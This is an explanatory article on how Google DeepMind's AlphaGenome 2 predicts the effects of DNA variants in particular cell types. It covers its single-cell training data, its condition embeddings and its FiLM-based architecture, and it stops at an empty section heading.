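# How AlphaGenome 2 predicts variant effects in individual cell types and states

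## Why the same DNA variant can matter in one cell type and not in another

AlphaGenome 2 is a deep-learning model that predicts how a change in DNA alters gene activity in a particular kind of cell. Google DeepMind released it on 11 November 2026, and Gayoso, Latysheva and colleagues (2026), in *AlphaGenome 2*, describe it as bridging single-cell biology and human genetics. Geneticists have linked thousands of small differences in DNA, called variants, to common diseases, and cell biologists have charted hundreds of cell types and the genes each one uses. But for most variants, nobody yet knows which gene the variant acts on or in which cells.

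### One genome, many kinds of cell

Almost every cell in the human body carries the same DNA, which is about three billion letters long. Different genes are active in a muscle cell than in a brain cell, as Malcom explains in *Study Sheds More Light on Genes’ ‘On/Off’ Switches*. A gene is active, or expressed, when the cell copies it into RNA, usually to make a protein. Only about 2% of the genome codes for proteins. Much of the remaining, non-coding DNA controls when and how strongly each gene is expressed.

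Copying starts at the promoter, a region upstream of the gene where the copying enzyme, RNA polymerase, and other proteins bind. Promoters work together with enhancers, according to *Promoter* from the US National Human Genome Research Institute (NHGRI). An enhancer is a stretch of non-coding DNA that raises a gene's activity, often from far away. The DNA folds to bring the enhancer and promoter close together. *Enhancer variants* likens enhancers to rheostats because they turn a gene's output up or down by degrees.

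Both depend on transcription factors, proteins that bind to short patterns of DNA letters. Each cell type makes a different set of these factors. It also packs its DNA differently, leaving some stretches open to regulating proteins and others out of reach. Biologists measure this openness as chromatin accessibility. An enhancer can therefore be active in liver cells and inactive in neurons, though both contain it. If a variant disrupts the pattern that one factor recognises, the gene loses some of its activity in cells where the enhancer is open and that factor is made. In other cells the variant has no effect, because the factor was not binding there.

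A variant can also create a binding site. In some patients with T-cell leukaemia, two extra DNA letters are inserted near *TAL1*, a gene that promotes cancer when it is too active. *Advancing regulatory variant effect prediction with AlphaGenome* (Avsec, Latysheva and colleagues, 2026) describes how the insertion forms a binding site for the transcription factor MYB, which creates a new enhancer and makes *TAL1*, 7,500 letters away, more active. The insertion would presumably have no effect in a cell without MYB.

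Cell-type-specific effects are more likely in enhancers than in promoters. Agarwal, Inoue and colleagues (2025), in *Massively parallel characterization of transcriptional regulatory elements*, tested more than 680,000 sequences in three cell types and found that the 200-letter cores of promoters act as "on switches" in all three, while enhancer activity is more tissue-specific. The ENCODE consortium's latest catalogue, *An expanded registry of candidate cis-regulatory elements* (2026), lists 2.37 million candidate regulatory elements in the human genome, and *Enhancer variants* estimates that any one mammalian cell type has 50,000 to 100,000 putative enhancers. The two counts use different definitions, so the comparison is rough, but it suggests that a cell uses a few per cent of the regulatory elements in its genome.

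### From a disease to a stretch of DNA

Most of what geneticists know about common disease comes from genome-wide association studies (GWAS). In these studies, researchers read the same set of variable positions in many people's DNA and test at each position whether one letter is more common among those with a disease or trait. *From association to mechanism in complex disease genetics* reports that about 80–90% of the associated variants found in large studies lie outside protein-coding DNA.

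That figure is limited evidence because about 98% of the genome is non-coding, so variants scattered at random would land there even more often. Their location within the non-coding DNA is better evidence. *Regulatory landscape enrichment analysis (RLEA)* cites studies in which GWAS variants turn up in open chromatin more often than expected by chance. Gerasimova, Chavez and colleagues (2013), in *Predicting Cell Types and Genetic Variations Contributing to Disease by Combining GWAS*, found the same excess of asthma variants in enhancers and promoters. It is reasonable to infer that many of these variants act by changing how much of a gene's product a cell makes.

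It is harder to identify which variant is responsible. Parents pass on chromosomes in long stretches, so nearby variants tend to be inherited together, which geneticists call linkage disequilibrium. If 40 variants always occur together and one of them raises the risk of a disease, all 40 will be more common among patients by the same margin, and counting patients cannot reveal which one is causal. In practice the correlation is rarely perfect, and very large studies can shorten the list, but several candidates often remain. *Transcriptional Dynamics at Brain Enhancers* describes a case where researchers found the variant and another where they did not. At the gene *RET*, they traced a raised risk of Hirschsprung disease, a bowel disorder, to a common variant inside an enhancer. At *SORL1*, a gene linked to Alzheimer's disease, they analysed the risk-carrying stretch in depth but could not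 identify the variant responsible.

A second kind of study looks for the affected gene. Researchers collect a tissue from many donors, read each donor's DNA, measure the expression of each gene, and test whether expression rises or falls with the number of copies of a variant that a donor carries. If it does, the variant is called an expression quantitative trait locus, or eQTL. For example, in data from GTEx, a project that measured gene expression in dozens of human tissues, people with a C instead of an A at one position on chromosome 22 have lower expression of the gene *APOL4*. An eQTL links a variant to a gene and a direction of effect, which a GWAS does not. But it is still a correlation across people, so linkage disequilibrium makes the causal variant hard to identify, as it does in a GWAS.

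### Where measurement falls short

Single-cell sequencing records which genes are active in each individual cell, so in principle it can be used to find eQTLs in every cell type separately. Biologists have used it to compile atlases covering many tissues and stages of development, but Gayoso, Mottram and colleagues note in *AlphaGenome 2 predicts regulatory activity and variant effects across cell states* that most atlases sample too few donors to map genetic effects directly. All the cells of one donor share one genome, so without other donors for comparison, 50,000 cells from a single donor show the effect of a variant no better than one blood sample would.

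Larger single-cell cohorts now exist, including the recent TenK10K study, but measuring the effects of rare variants is still out of reach. A thousand donors carry 2,000 copies of each non-sex chromosome, so a variant present on one copy in a thousand will turn up about twice, and two carriers are too few to separate its effect from the ordinary differences between people. eQTL studies also remain largely confined to the few tissues that are easy to get, because donors can give blood but hardly any will give a piece of living brain. Gayoso and colleagues think these limits partly explain why known eQTLs leave so many GWAS findings unexplained.

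Experiments avoid the problem of correlation because the researcher makes the change and measures its effect. In a massively parallel reporter assay, researchers put thousands of short DNA sequences into cells, each with a reporter gene and a barcode. They then measure how much RNA each barcode yields per copy of its DNA. Agarwal and colleagues could test more than 200,000 sequences in one experiment.

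However, the assay tests a sequence outside its normal position in the genome. In older versions, the sequence never enters a chromosome. Agarwal and colleagues used a virus that inserts the DNA into the genome, which is an improvement, but the virus inserts it at random, so the result is an average over many foreign locations. The measurement therefore excludes the effects of an enhancer's normal surroundings, including how the DNA is packed and how far away the target gene is. The range of cells is also narrow. Agarwal and colleagues used a liver line, a blood line and a stem cell line, and the stem cells took up the virus so much less readily that the team tested only 30,121 of the 83,201 potential enhancers it had identified in them.

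Altering the DNA in its original place would give the cleanest answer, but it is slow. Gayoso and colleagues observe that such methods reach only a limited set of locations, in cell types that tolerate the procedure. One collection of experimentally validated enhancer-gene pairs, which Avsec and colleagues use as a benchmark, contains 471 pairs, while the ENCODE registry lists 2.37 million candidate elements. About 9 billion single-letter changes are possible in the human genome, and Google DeepMind (2026) calls testing each of them in the laboratory practically impossible. Repeating the tests in every cell type would multiply the work by several hundred.

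### Predicting from the sequence: AlphaGenome 1

Sequence-to-function models, which predict from a DNA sequence what laboratory assays would measure along it, can help with some of this. AlphaGenome 1, which DeepMind announced in June 2025 and described in *Nature* in January 2026, takes in one million letters of human or mouse DNA. It predicts 5,930 tracks for a human sequence and 1,128 for a mouse sequence. A track is one assay's signal in one sample, with a value for each position along the DNA or for each small block of positions. *AlphaGenome*, the preprint by Avsec, Latysheva and colleagues, breaks the tracks down by assay, and the table groups the assays by what they measure.

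| What the assays measure | Human tracks | Mouse tracks | Letters per value |
|---|---|---|---|
| RNA from genes | 667 | 173 | 1 |
| Where copying into RNA starts | 558 | 188 | 1 |
| Chromatin accessibility | 472 | 85 | 1 |
| Where the cell cuts and rejoins RNA (splicing) | 1,472 | 364 | 1 |
| Chemical marks on the proteins that package DNA | 1,116 | 183 | 128 |
| Binding of transcription factors | 1,617 | 127 | 128 |
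| Contacts between distant stretches of DNA | 28 | 8 | 2,048 |

The model takes a long input so that it can include distant enhancers. In 465 of the 471 validated pairs, the enhancer lies within a million letters of its gene. To examine a variant, a user runs the model twice, once with the ordinary sequence and once with the altered letter, and compares the two sets of tracks. For the *APOL4* variant, the model predicted the drop in expression seen in GTEx donors.

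The model learns from the reference genome, by comparing the thousands of places where a given pattern of letters occurs with the places where it does not. It never compares one person with another, so linkage disequilibrium does not directly affect what it learns, and a variant carried by a single family is as easy to enter as a common one. There is some evidence that this is a real advantage. Avsec and colleagues counted the GWAS findings for which they could tell whether the variant raises or lowers the activity of a plausible target gene. Among the rarest fifth of variants, AlphaGenome 1 predicted the direction about four times as often as a standard method based on eQTLs.

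AlphaGenome 1 can be wrong about a variant's effect, and for many variants it makes no confident prediction. When the cut-off is set so that the model predicts the direction of the effect correctly 90% of the time, it recovers 41% of the eQTLs from GTEx, compared with 19% for Borzoi, an earlier model of the same type. Accuracy also declines as the variant gets further from the gene, and Avsec and colleagues list enhancers more than 100,000 letters away among the unsolved problems. More relevant to this section, they also report that predicting how a variant's effect differs between tissues or cell types remains challenging.

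### How an average hides a cell type

Part of the difficulty is that AlphaGenome 1 was trained on bulk data, which researchers measure from many cells at once. If the sample is a piece of tissue, the result is an average over every cell type in it.

An invented example shows what the averaging does. Let every cell in a tissue express a gene at a level of 100, and let a variant halve that level in one cell type, which makes up 5% of the cells. The tissue average becomes

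0.95 × 100 + 0.05 × 50 = 97.5

The gene has lost half its activity in the relevant cells, but the bulk measurement has fallen by only 2.5%, a drop that differences between samples could easily hide.

How far the average falls depends on how much of the gene's RNA comes from the affected cells, and the effect is harder to detect when all cells express the gene equally. If the rare cell type expressed the gene ten times as strongly as its neighbours, it would supply about a third of the RNA, and the average would fall by some 17%. If no other cell used the gene, the average would fall by the full 50%. Bulk data can therefore reveal an effect on a gene that only one cell type uses. They are poor at detecting cell-type-specific effects on genes that many cell types share, and they don't show which cells changed, because a fall of 2.5% could also come from a slight effect in every cell. If a variant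 raises expression in one cell type and lowers it in another, the average may not change at all.

Laboratories run bulk assays on cell lines and sorted cells as well as on mixed tissue, and AlphaGenome 1 can be quite specific for those samples. When Avsec and colleagues scored the leukaemia mutations near *TAL1* on all the RNA tracks, the mutations stood out from random insertions most clearly in the thymus and in early blood cells, where one would expect a T-cell leukaemia to originate. But sorted samples exist for only a minority of cell types. *Multiomics and deep learning dissect regulatory syntax in human development* reports a single-cell atlas of 203 cell types with just over a million stretches of open chromatin, 14.9% of which were missing from the version of ENCODE's registry used in the study. A disproportionate number of the missing stretches came from the brain and the eye. The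 paper interprets this as a sign that bulk data overlook elements specific to one cell type. Some of the stretches may be missing because ENCODE had sampled little developing tissue, so 14.9% is better read as an upper bound on what averaging conceals.

Even with better data, the way these models learn would still favour what cells have in common. A model with thousands of outputs is trained on a score that combines all of them. Nagai, Murphy and colleagues (2026), in *Toward Interpretable and Generalizable AI in Regulatory Genomics*, point out that many regulatory programs are the same across cell types, such as those for the housekeeping genes that every cell needs. A model can therefore score well by learning the shared patterns and neglecting small differences, such as those between two related kinds of immune cell. Such a model will look accurate overall but miss the differences between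 cell types that a geneticist cares about. Nagai and colleagues mention partial remedies, including further training on a chosen dataset and showing the model more of the examples that differ between cell types, but they regard the general problem as open.

AlphaGenome 1 is also limited to a fixed list of tracks. If nobody had run an assay on a cell type when DeepMind assembled the data, the model has no output for it, and adding one requires further training. Other groups had already tried training on single-cell data or giving a model the cell type as an extra input. Gayoso and colleagues judged that neither step alone had been shown to substantially improve on models such as AlphaGenome 1.

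AlphaGenome 2 is designed to predict, from a million letters of DNA and a given tissue, cell type or cell state, how genes are regulated in those cells and how a variant would change that. It is also meant to do this for cells that were not in its training data, as long as someone has measured which genes they express.

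## The training data: turning single cells into measurements for each cell type

To learn how gene regulation differs between cell types, AlphaGenome 2 needs separate measurements for each type. Most of its new training data come from laboratory methods that measure one cell at a time. A single cell yields very little data, so for most of the training Gayoso and colleagues used measurements summed over all the cells of each type.

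### What a single cell yields

Single-cell RNA sequencing (scRNA-seq) counts RNA molecules cell by cell. Researchers separate tissue into single cells and, in the most common version, trap each cell in a droplet with a tiny bead coated in short DNA strands that carry a barcode unique to that bead. The strands bind RNA from the cell, enzymes copy that RNA into DNA together with the barcode, and a machine sequences the copies from all the cells at once. Software then uses the barcodes to assign each copy to a cell and matches each copy to a gene, producing a table of counts for every gene in every cell.

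Most entries in that table are zeros, because humans have about 20,000 protein-coding genes and a typical droplet experiment catches only thousands of RNA molecules per cell. A zero can mean that the gene is off or that the experiment missed its RNA. If each cell holds ten RNA molecules from a gene and the method has a 10% chance of catching each one, it will miss all ten in about 35% of cells (0.9¹⁰), and the gene will appear to be off in those cells.

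Single-cell ATAC sequencing (scATAC-seq) measures chromatin accessibility. An enzyme cuts DNA where it is open and attaches a sequencing tag at the cut, and barcodes again show which cell each fragment came from. These data are even sparser than RNA data because a cell may contain dozens of RNA molecules from an active gene but usually has only two copies of any enhancer for the enzyme to cut. In a single cell, an open enhancer therefore usually has no detected cut.

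### Adding up the cells of one type

To address this, researchers pool cells. They group cells with similar expression, use known marker genes to identify each group's cell type, and add up the counts within each group. The sum is called a pseudobulk because it resembles a bulk measurement of a pure sample. The following counts are invented and describe four cells of one type.

| | Cell 1 | Cell 2 | Cell 3 | Cell 4 | Sum | Per million |
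|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gene A | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 2 | 100 |
| Gene B | 3 | 5 | 2 | 4 | 14 | 700 |
| All genes | 4,000 | 6,000 | 5,000 | 5,000 | 20,000 | 1,000,000 |

Gene A isn't detected in two of the four cells, but its level in the sum is 2 in 20,000, or 100 per million. Dividing by the total makes samples of different sizes comparable. Google DeepMind's *Model output metadata*, part of the model's documentation, gives single-cell expression in this per-million unit, with one value per gene. For accessibility, the pseudobulk is a track with a value at every DNA letter.

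Four cells are still far too few. When molecules are caught at random, the typical error of a count is about its square root, so a count of 2 is uncertain by about 1.4, or 70%. A thousand such cells would yield about 500 molecules of gene A, with an error of about 22, or 4.5%. An atlas with 10,000 cells from the previous section's invented tissue would contain 500 cells of the type that made up 5% of it, enough to measure gene A to within about 6%. A cell type that made up 0.1% would supply ten cells and about five molecules, with an error of 45%. Pooling works well for cell types that make up a few per cent of a tissue, but measurements of the rarest types stay noisy unless the atlas is very large.

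A pseudobulk is also still an average over cells. If a study gives resting and activated immune cells the same label, the pseudobulk mixes their signals, just as a bulk sample mixes signals from the cell types of a tissue.

### What went into the model

According to Google DeepMind, AlphaGenome 1's bulk data came mainly from ENCODE, GTEx, the 4D Nucleome project, which studies how DNA folds, and FANTOM5, which mapped where cells start copying DNA into RNA. AlphaGenome 2 keeps the same kinds of bulk data and adds modestly to most of them. The largest new component is 3,977 pseudobulk tracks of expression and accessibility. Gayoso and colleagues took these from 36 human and mouse studies, many of which measured both.

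The table, based on the model's documentation, compares how many human tissues, cell lines and cell types have at least one measurement of each kind.

| Measurement | AlphaGenome 1 | AlphaGenome 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Gene expression, bulk | 285 | 306 |
| Gene expression, single-cell | none | 1,943 |
| Where copying into RNA starts (CAGE) | 264 | 268 |
| Accessibility, bulk (DNase-seq) | 305 | 330 |
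| Accessibility, bulk (ATAC-seq) | 167 | 178 |
| Accessibility, single-cell | none | 704 |
| DNA methylation | none | 185 |
| Chemical marks on DNA-packaging proteins | 219 | 221 |
| Binding of transcription factors | 163 | 181 |
| Splicing | 282 | 227 |
| Contacts between distant stretches of DNA | 12 | 73 |

Single-cell expression covers more than six times as many kinds of sample as bulk expression. The documentation lists 5,028 human tracks for single-cell expression, more than the 3,977 in the whole single-cell corpus, because it counts the two strands of DNA separately. Counting each pair once gives 2,514 human expression tracks. Subtracting these and the 731 human accessibility tracks from the 3,977 would leave about 730 for the mouse.

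Other kinds of data grew much less, and a few shrank. The splicing data cover fewer samples than before. AlphaGenome 2 also drops PRO-cap, another assay of where copying starts, which AlphaGenome 1 had for six kinds of cell. Google DeepMind's *FAQs* directs users who need PRO-cap predictions to the older model. Droplet methods can't supply the missing splicing data because they usually read only one end of each RNA molecule, which identifies the gene but shows little of how the cell cut and rejoined its RNA. The model still depends on bulk experiments for splicing, transcription factors, marks on packaging proteins and DNA contacts.

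Gayoso and colleagues added DNA methylation as a new modality, with data for 185 human conditions, some from bulk samples and some from single cells. Cells attach a methyl group, a small chemical tag, to many CpG sites, where a C is followed by a G. Active promoters and enhancers tend to have few of these tags, so the pattern differs between cell types. The measurement at each site is the fraction of DNA copies that carry the tag.

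Gayoso and colleagues also assembled 107 million scRNA-seq profiles, each from one human cell. They used these individual profiles only in the last of four training stages, where the model learns to work from a cell's expression instead of the name of its type. The profiles come from CELLxGENE, a public repository of single-cell datasets, and from the human studies behind the pseudobulks. Some cells therefore contributed twice, first as part of a pseudobulk and later individually. Training draws samples from the collection, so it may not have used all 107 million profiles. A Chinese news report, 凤凰网's *谷歌DeepMind推出AlphaGenome 2* (2026), cites DeepMind for the figure of 68 tissues but describes the cells as human and mouse. Gayoso and colleagues describe all 107 million as human. The mouse data are in the pseudobulks and the bulk assays.

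### How one name ties the assays together

Combining data from dozens of laboratories requires deciding which samples count as the same kind of cell. Gayoso and colleagues did this using ontologies, standard vocabularies that give each biological concept a fixed identifier. AlphaGenome 1 already labelled its tracks this way, and Google DeepMind's *Navigating data ontologies* shows examples. T cells are CL:0000084 in the Cell Ontology, and K562, a cell line grown from a leukaemia patient, is EFO:0002067 in a vocabulary that covers cell lines. Tissues have identifiers from UBERON, an anatomical vocabulary. AlphaGenome 2 can also join two terms, such as those for blood and a kind of memory T cell, so the same cell type can have separate entries for different organs.

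In AlphaGenome 1, the identifier was only a label for looking up tracks. Each track had its own output, and no input indicated that, for example, the T-cell accessibility and T-cell expression tracks came from the same cells. In AlphaGenome 2, all the measurements under one identifier form a reference condition, and the model has a single internal representation for it.

Suppose one laboratory has measured expression in one kind of liver cell, another has measured accessibility, and nobody has measured the marks on its packaging proteins. During training, the errors on both datasets adjust the same representation, so each dataset can improve the model's predictions of the other. From other cells, in which laboratories have measured all three, the model can learn how the marks relate to open DNA and active genes. It can then predict the marks in the liver cell, which is called imputation.

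Imputation matters because most combinations of assay and cell type are missing. The three accessibility assays in the table cover at most 1,212 conditions in total, so at least 731 of the 1,943 conditions with single-cell expression have no accessibility measurement. For transcription factors, the human data cover 772 factors and 181 conditions, or about 140,000 possible pairs, but the 1,709 measured tracks cover little more than 1% of those pairs. The mouse data cover only 47 factors.

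Google DeepMind labels each predicted track by how much support it has. "Observed" means the training data included that kind of measurement for that condition. "Imputed, supported" means the training data lacked that measurement, but the model can infer the track from something else measured in the same condition. "Imputed, exploratory" covers predictions that nobody has benchmarked, and Google DeepMind advises users to treat them as hypotheses.

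However, samples with the same name can still differ. In the examples in Google DeepMind's *Quick start*, a guide to AlphaGenome 1, the accessibility track for lung comes from embryonic tissue in ENCODE, while the track for where transcription starts comes from FANTOM5. If a condition combines such samples, the model may treat a difference between embryo and adult as a difference between assays. Users can't easily check whether the donors' life stages match, because the documented track descriptions for AlphaGenome 2 have no field for life stage, unlike those for AlphaGenome 1.

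### What the data cannot teach

The first source of error is how cells are named. According to the documentation, the pseudobulks follow the labels that each study's authors chose, which were later matched to ontology terms. Authors differ in how finely they divide cells. AlphaGenome 1's accessibility data, for example, had one entry for T cells and another for CD4-positive T cells, which are a kind of T cell. If one study uses the broad name and another the narrow one, the same kind of cell ends up in two conditions, and the model has to learn from the measurements that they overlap. Two studies can also give the same name to different cells. AlphaGenome 1's accessibility track for motor neurons came from cells grown in a dish, which may differ from motor neurons in a spinal cord.

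Batch effects are differences that come from how a laboratory handled its samples. For example, taking tissue apart can switch on stress genes. Fragile cells such as neurons often do not survive this step, so researchers extract and sequence their nuclei instead, and the mix of RNA in a nucleus differs from that in a whole cell. To account for some of these differences, Gayoso and colleagues give the model separate outputs for each sequencing chemistry and for cells and nuclei. Accessibility has five outputs, one per protocol. Separate outputs make it possible to attribute a difference that recurs across many cell types to the method rather than the cells.

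This works best when laboratories have measured the same cell type in several ways, but they have done so for few cell types. The 731 human single-cell accessibility tracks cover 704 conditions, so at least 677 of those have data from only one protocol. For expression, at least 1,372 of the 1,943 conditions have only one combination of chemistry and sample type. The model can still learn the general effect of a protocol from the remaining conditions. But if a single laboratory supplied all the data for a cell type, an oddity in that laboratory's data will look like a property of the cells.

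The training data also lack cell types that nobody has sampled. The Human Cell Atlas, an international effort to chart every cell type in the body, is unfinished, and some tissues, including the inner ear and the earliest stages of the embryo, are hard to obtain from living or recently deceased donors. Repositories such as CELLxGENE grow according to what laboratories choose to study, so more cells do not always mean wider coverage. For example, another million blood cells would add little information about the ear, even though they would improve the data on blood. Google DeepMind says that users can apply the model to many cell types beyond its catalogue, but warns that it may miss variation in data that differ substantially from its training data.

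Disease states are also hard to represent, because each reference condition stands for a tissue, a cell line or a cell type, and an ordinary cell-type term does not distinguish an inflamed gut from a healthy one. Many of the cell lines that laboratories use most, including K562, come from cancers and have spent decades in culture. The individual profiles in the last training stage can represent a diseased state more directly, because they describe what each cell expresses. But they contain only RNA data, so the model's predictions about a diseased cell's chromatin rely on what it has learned from other cells.

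The ancestry of the donors is uneven too. Most donors to GTEx, whose data both models use, were of European descent. This probably does less harm here than in an eQTL study, because AlphaGenome 2, like its predecessor, learns from the reference genome and not from differences between donors. Where a donor's DNA differs from the reference, the model is trained to match the donor's measurements to a sequence the donor did not have. This adds little noise overall, because a person differs from the reference at a few million of three billion positions. A narrow range of donors is likely to matter more for cell states, because people who live in similar places share infections, diets and medicines, and these change which genes their cells use.

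## How the model is told which cell to predict for

AlphaGenome 2 takes as input a stretch of DNA, a species (human or mouse) and a condition, which can be a tissue, a cell line, a cell type or a cell state. AlphaGenome 1 took only the DNA and the species, and predicted all its tracks at once. The two models have a similar overall structure, but in AlphaGenome 2 the condition changes how the network processes the DNA, starting with the earliest layers.

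### From DNA to tracks

Suppose a researcher wants to know how open the chromatin around a gene is in liver cells. The researcher selects a liver cell type as the condition and enters 1,048,576 letters of DNA with the gene near the middle. The model accepts shorter inputs, down to 16,384 letters, but Google DeepMind recommends the full length for accuracy. The software turns each letter into four numbers, one each for A, C, G and T, with a 1 for the letter present and a 0 for the other three.

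The first part of the network, the encoder, consists mainly of convolutions. A convolution slides a short window of weights along the DNA and computes a weighted sum at each position. The network learns these weights during training, and the sum is high where the DNA letters match the pattern in the weights. Each layer has many windows, and each produces its own series of values along the sequence, called a channel. One early channel might be high wherever the DNA contains the binding pattern of a particular transcription factor. Later layers combine channels, so they can respond to several patterns that occur side by side. Between layers, the encoder merges neighbouring positions, which shortens the sequence.

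The shortening makes the next part, a transformer, practical to run. A transformer compares every position with every other, and a million positions would give about a trillion pairs. With one position for every 128 letters, there are 8,192 positions and 67 million pairs. For each position, the transformer calculates how relevant the others are and adds information from the most relevant ones. The values at a promoter can therefore reflect an enhancer several hundred thousand letters away.

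The decoder then lengthens the sequence back to one position per letter. Merging positions blurs the exact location of a pattern, so the decoder also receives the encoder's detailed results from before each merge. This arrangement is called a U-Net. AlphaGenome 1's model card, *Access AlphaGenome on Hugging Face*, describes the same order of encoder, transformer and decoder.

Finally, small layers called output heads convert the channels into predicted measurements. Google DeepMind lists 15 types of output, of which 14 are predictions from the DNA and one is a set of numbers describing cells the user has supplied.

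| Predicted measurement | One value for each | Also in AlphaGenome 1? |
|---|---|---|
| Gene expression, bulk | letter | yes |
| Gene expression, single-cell | gene | no |
| Gene expression, single-cell, with noise removed | gene | no |
| Where copying into RNA starts (CAGE) | letter | yes |
| Accessibility, bulk (DNase-seq) | letter | yes |
| Accessibility, bulk (ATAC-seq) | letter | yes |
| Accessibility, single-cell | letter | no |
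| DNA methylation | letter | no |
| Chemical marks on DNA-packaging proteins | 128 letters | yes |
| Binding of transcription factors | 128 letters | yes |
| Where RNA can be cut and rejoined | letter | yes, but identical for all cells |
| How often the cell uses each of those places | letter | yes |
| Which of those places the cell joins | pair of places | yes |
| Contacts between distant stretches of DNA | pair of 2,048-letter blocks | yes |

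The noise-free version of single-cell expression is available only for human cells that users describe with their own data. The contact map for a full-length input is a grid of 512 by 512 blocks.

Each head has a fixed list of readouts. The head for chemical marks has 43 and the head for transcription factors has 911, counting separate readouts for some marks and factors that were measured with different sequencing methods. A track is one readout in one condition. No head is specific to liver cells or any other condition, so everything specific to the liver has to come from the condition.

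### How a condition adjusts the network

The model represents each condition as 256 numbers, called the condition embedding. Gayoso and colleagues keep a table of these embeddings, with one row for every reference condition. Training adjusts the embeddings together with the rest of the network to bring the predictions for each condition closer to its measurements, so similar cells probably end up with similar numbers. For cells not in the table, a cell encoder computes the embedding from single-cell expression data. The model also adds an embedding for the species.

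The embedding acts on the network through feature-wise linear modulation, or FiLM. Perez, Strub and colleagues (2017) developed this method in *FiLM* for a network that answers questions about pictures. The network must process the same picture differently depending on whether the question is about the colour of a cylinder or the number of cubes, so the question determines how much each channel counts. On CLEVR, a standard test of this kind, the error was 2.3%, compared with 4.5% for the best earlier method with comparable training information. AlphaGenome 2 uses DNA in place of the picture and the condition in place of the question.

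The encoder and decoder consist of convolutional blocks, and the transformer has blocks of its own. In every one of these blocks, the network first normalises the channels, which brings their values to a standard size. A FiLM layer then uses the condition to compute a scale and an offset for each channel, and replaces the channel's value x with

scale × x + offset

To get these two numbers, the layer multiplies and shifts the numbers in the embedding by learned amounts and dampens the negative ones. It then takes one weighted sum for the scale and another for the offset. The tanh function limits the scale to between −1 and 1, but the offset has no limit. Each FiLM layer learns its own weights, so the same embedding can have different effects at different depths of the network.

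As an invented example, suppose one channel responds to the binding pattern of HNF4A, a transcription factor that is abundant in liver cells and scarce in neurons. After normalisation, the channel's value is 2.0 at a strong match, 0.5 at a weak match and −0.5 where there is no match.

| | Before FiLM | Liver cell: scale 0.9, offset 0.2 | Neuron: scale 0.1, offset −0.1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Strong match | 2.0 | 2.00 | 0.10 |
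| Weak match | 0.5 | 0.65 | −0.05 |
| No match | −0.5 | −0.25 | −0.15 |

A strong match exceeds the background by 2.25 in the liver cell but by only 0.25 in the neuron. The later layers therefore receive almost no signal from the pattern in the neuron, even though the DNA is the same.

If a variant turns the strong match into a weak one, the channel falls by 1.35 in the liver cell and by 0.15 in the neuron. This nine-to-one ratio is the same as the ratio of the two scales. The offset cancels because the layer adds it both with and without the variant. It can still matter if the next step suppresses negative values, as is common in convolutional networks, because it then determines which matches get through. In the neuron, the weak match is below zero and would be suppressed.

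A scale between −1 and 1 can weaken a channel, switch it off or reverse its sign, but it can't amplify it. The strong match and the background are 2.5 apart before the FiLM layer, and no condition can move them further apart. The offset shifts both by the same amount, so it can't widen the gap. The scales in Perez and colleagues' network had no such limit.

The restriction is probably less severe than it sounds, because weakening all the other channels has much the same effect as strengthening one, and the next layer's weights, which all conditions share, can amplify whatever remains. It also prevents any single condition from scaling a channel up to extreme values, which presumably makes training more stable.

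At the start of training, the condition has almost no influence. Gayoso and colleagues set the relevant weights to around 10⁻⁸, so the input to tanh is practically 1 for every channel and condition. Every scale starts at tanh(1), or about 0.76, and every offset starts at zero. In effect, training begins with one model for all cells, and differences develop as they reduce the error. From 0.76, a scale can fall to zero but can rise by no more than 31%. Starting at tanh(0) = 0 would have blocked the signal entirely, while starting very close to 1 would have made the scales hard to change, because tanh is almost flat there.

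AlphaGenome 1 used batch normalisation, which standardises values using statistics from many training examples. AlphaGenome 2 instead uses methods that normalise each example separately. This suits a conditional model because examples from different cell types would otherwise affect one another's values.

A FiLM layer applies the same scale and offset at every position along the DNA. The embedding for liver cells therefore sets which sequence patterns count, not where enhancers are open in the liver. The network still has to predict from the sequence where the chromatin is open, which is essential for studying variants because a stored map of open enhancers would stay the same when a DNA letter changed.

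### One shared result or one for each condition

AlphaGenome 1 processes a piece of DNA once for all cell types, producing one set of channels that all tracks share. Each track is essentially its own weighted sum of those channels. A liver track and a neuron track differ only in this last step, so the shared channels have to contain the information needed to predict tracks for every cell type. Gayoso and colleagues describe this as efficient but say it spreads the model's capacity thinly, making slight differences between related cell types hard to capture.

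Suppose there were only one shared channel, with a weight of 0.8 for liver cells and 0.2 for neurons. Every variant would then have a predicted effect four times as large in liver cells as in neurons. With many channels, the ratio can differ from variant to variant, but the prediction for each cell type is still a weighted mixture of the same channels. The final weights can't separate two kinds of T cell at an enhancer where none of the channels does.

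AlphaGenome 2 computes a new set of channels for each condition. For example, AlphaGenome 1 has four tracks, shared by all human cells, for the places where a cell can cut and rejoin its RNA, whereas AlphaGenome 2 has five for each condition.

This flexibility requires more computing time. With AlphaGenome 1, the two runs needed to score a variant cover every track. With AlphaGenome 2, scoring a variant in all 1,943 human conditions that have single-cell expression data would take 3,886 runs. Because the condition affects even the earliest layers, runs for different cell types can't share much of their computation. Users therefore have to choose which cells to examine or spend the computing time on a broad search. Google DeepMind still directs users to AlphaGenome 1 if they want to score a variant across all tissues and cell types at once.

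### Why the condition has to enter early

A model could instead process the DNA once without a condition and adapt only its last layers to each cell type, which would take less computation. Gayoso and colleagues tested this in an ablation, an experiment in which researchers remove or move one part of a model to measure how much it contributes. When only the output layer or the decoder received the condition, the model was hardly better than one without any condition. Most of the improvement came from conditioning the transformer and the encoder.

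The roles of the network's layers suggest why. Suppose a gene has two distant enhancers, one active in liver cells and the other in neurons. To predict the gene's expression, the transformer has to bring information about the enhancers to the promoter. Without a condition, it must keep the information about each enhancer separate so that later layers can use the right one. This is feasible for two enhancers and two cell types, but a gene may have dozens of enhancers, the catalogue has many hundreds of conditions, and the number of channels is fixed. The network therefore has to compress the information, and the training score rewards it mainly for keeping what cells have in common, as Nagai and colleagues pointed out for models with many outputs.

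If the encoder receives the condition, it can suppress the binding patterns of neuronal factors in a liver prediction before the transformer runs, so the transformer's channels need to carry only what matters in the liver. Whether two neighbouring binding sites act together depends on whether the cell makes both factors. The encoder can also take this into account while its channels still represent the two sites separately.

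The gain from conditioning the encoder and transformer seems to come more from where the adjustable layers are in the network than from how many there are. The decoder has a FiLM layer in each of its convolutional blocks, yet conditioning it helped very little. By that point the network has already combined information from distant positions in the sequence, and the decoder can't recover distinctions that the transformer has dropped.

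Gayoso and colleagues credit AlphaGenome 2's sharper distinction between cell types to early conditioning and the larger training data together, so the ablation doesn't mean that early conditioning accounts for all of the progress over AlphaGenome 1. The two probably depend on each other, because a conditioned network can learn the difference between two kinds of T cell only if someone has measured them separately.

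### What earlier models lacked

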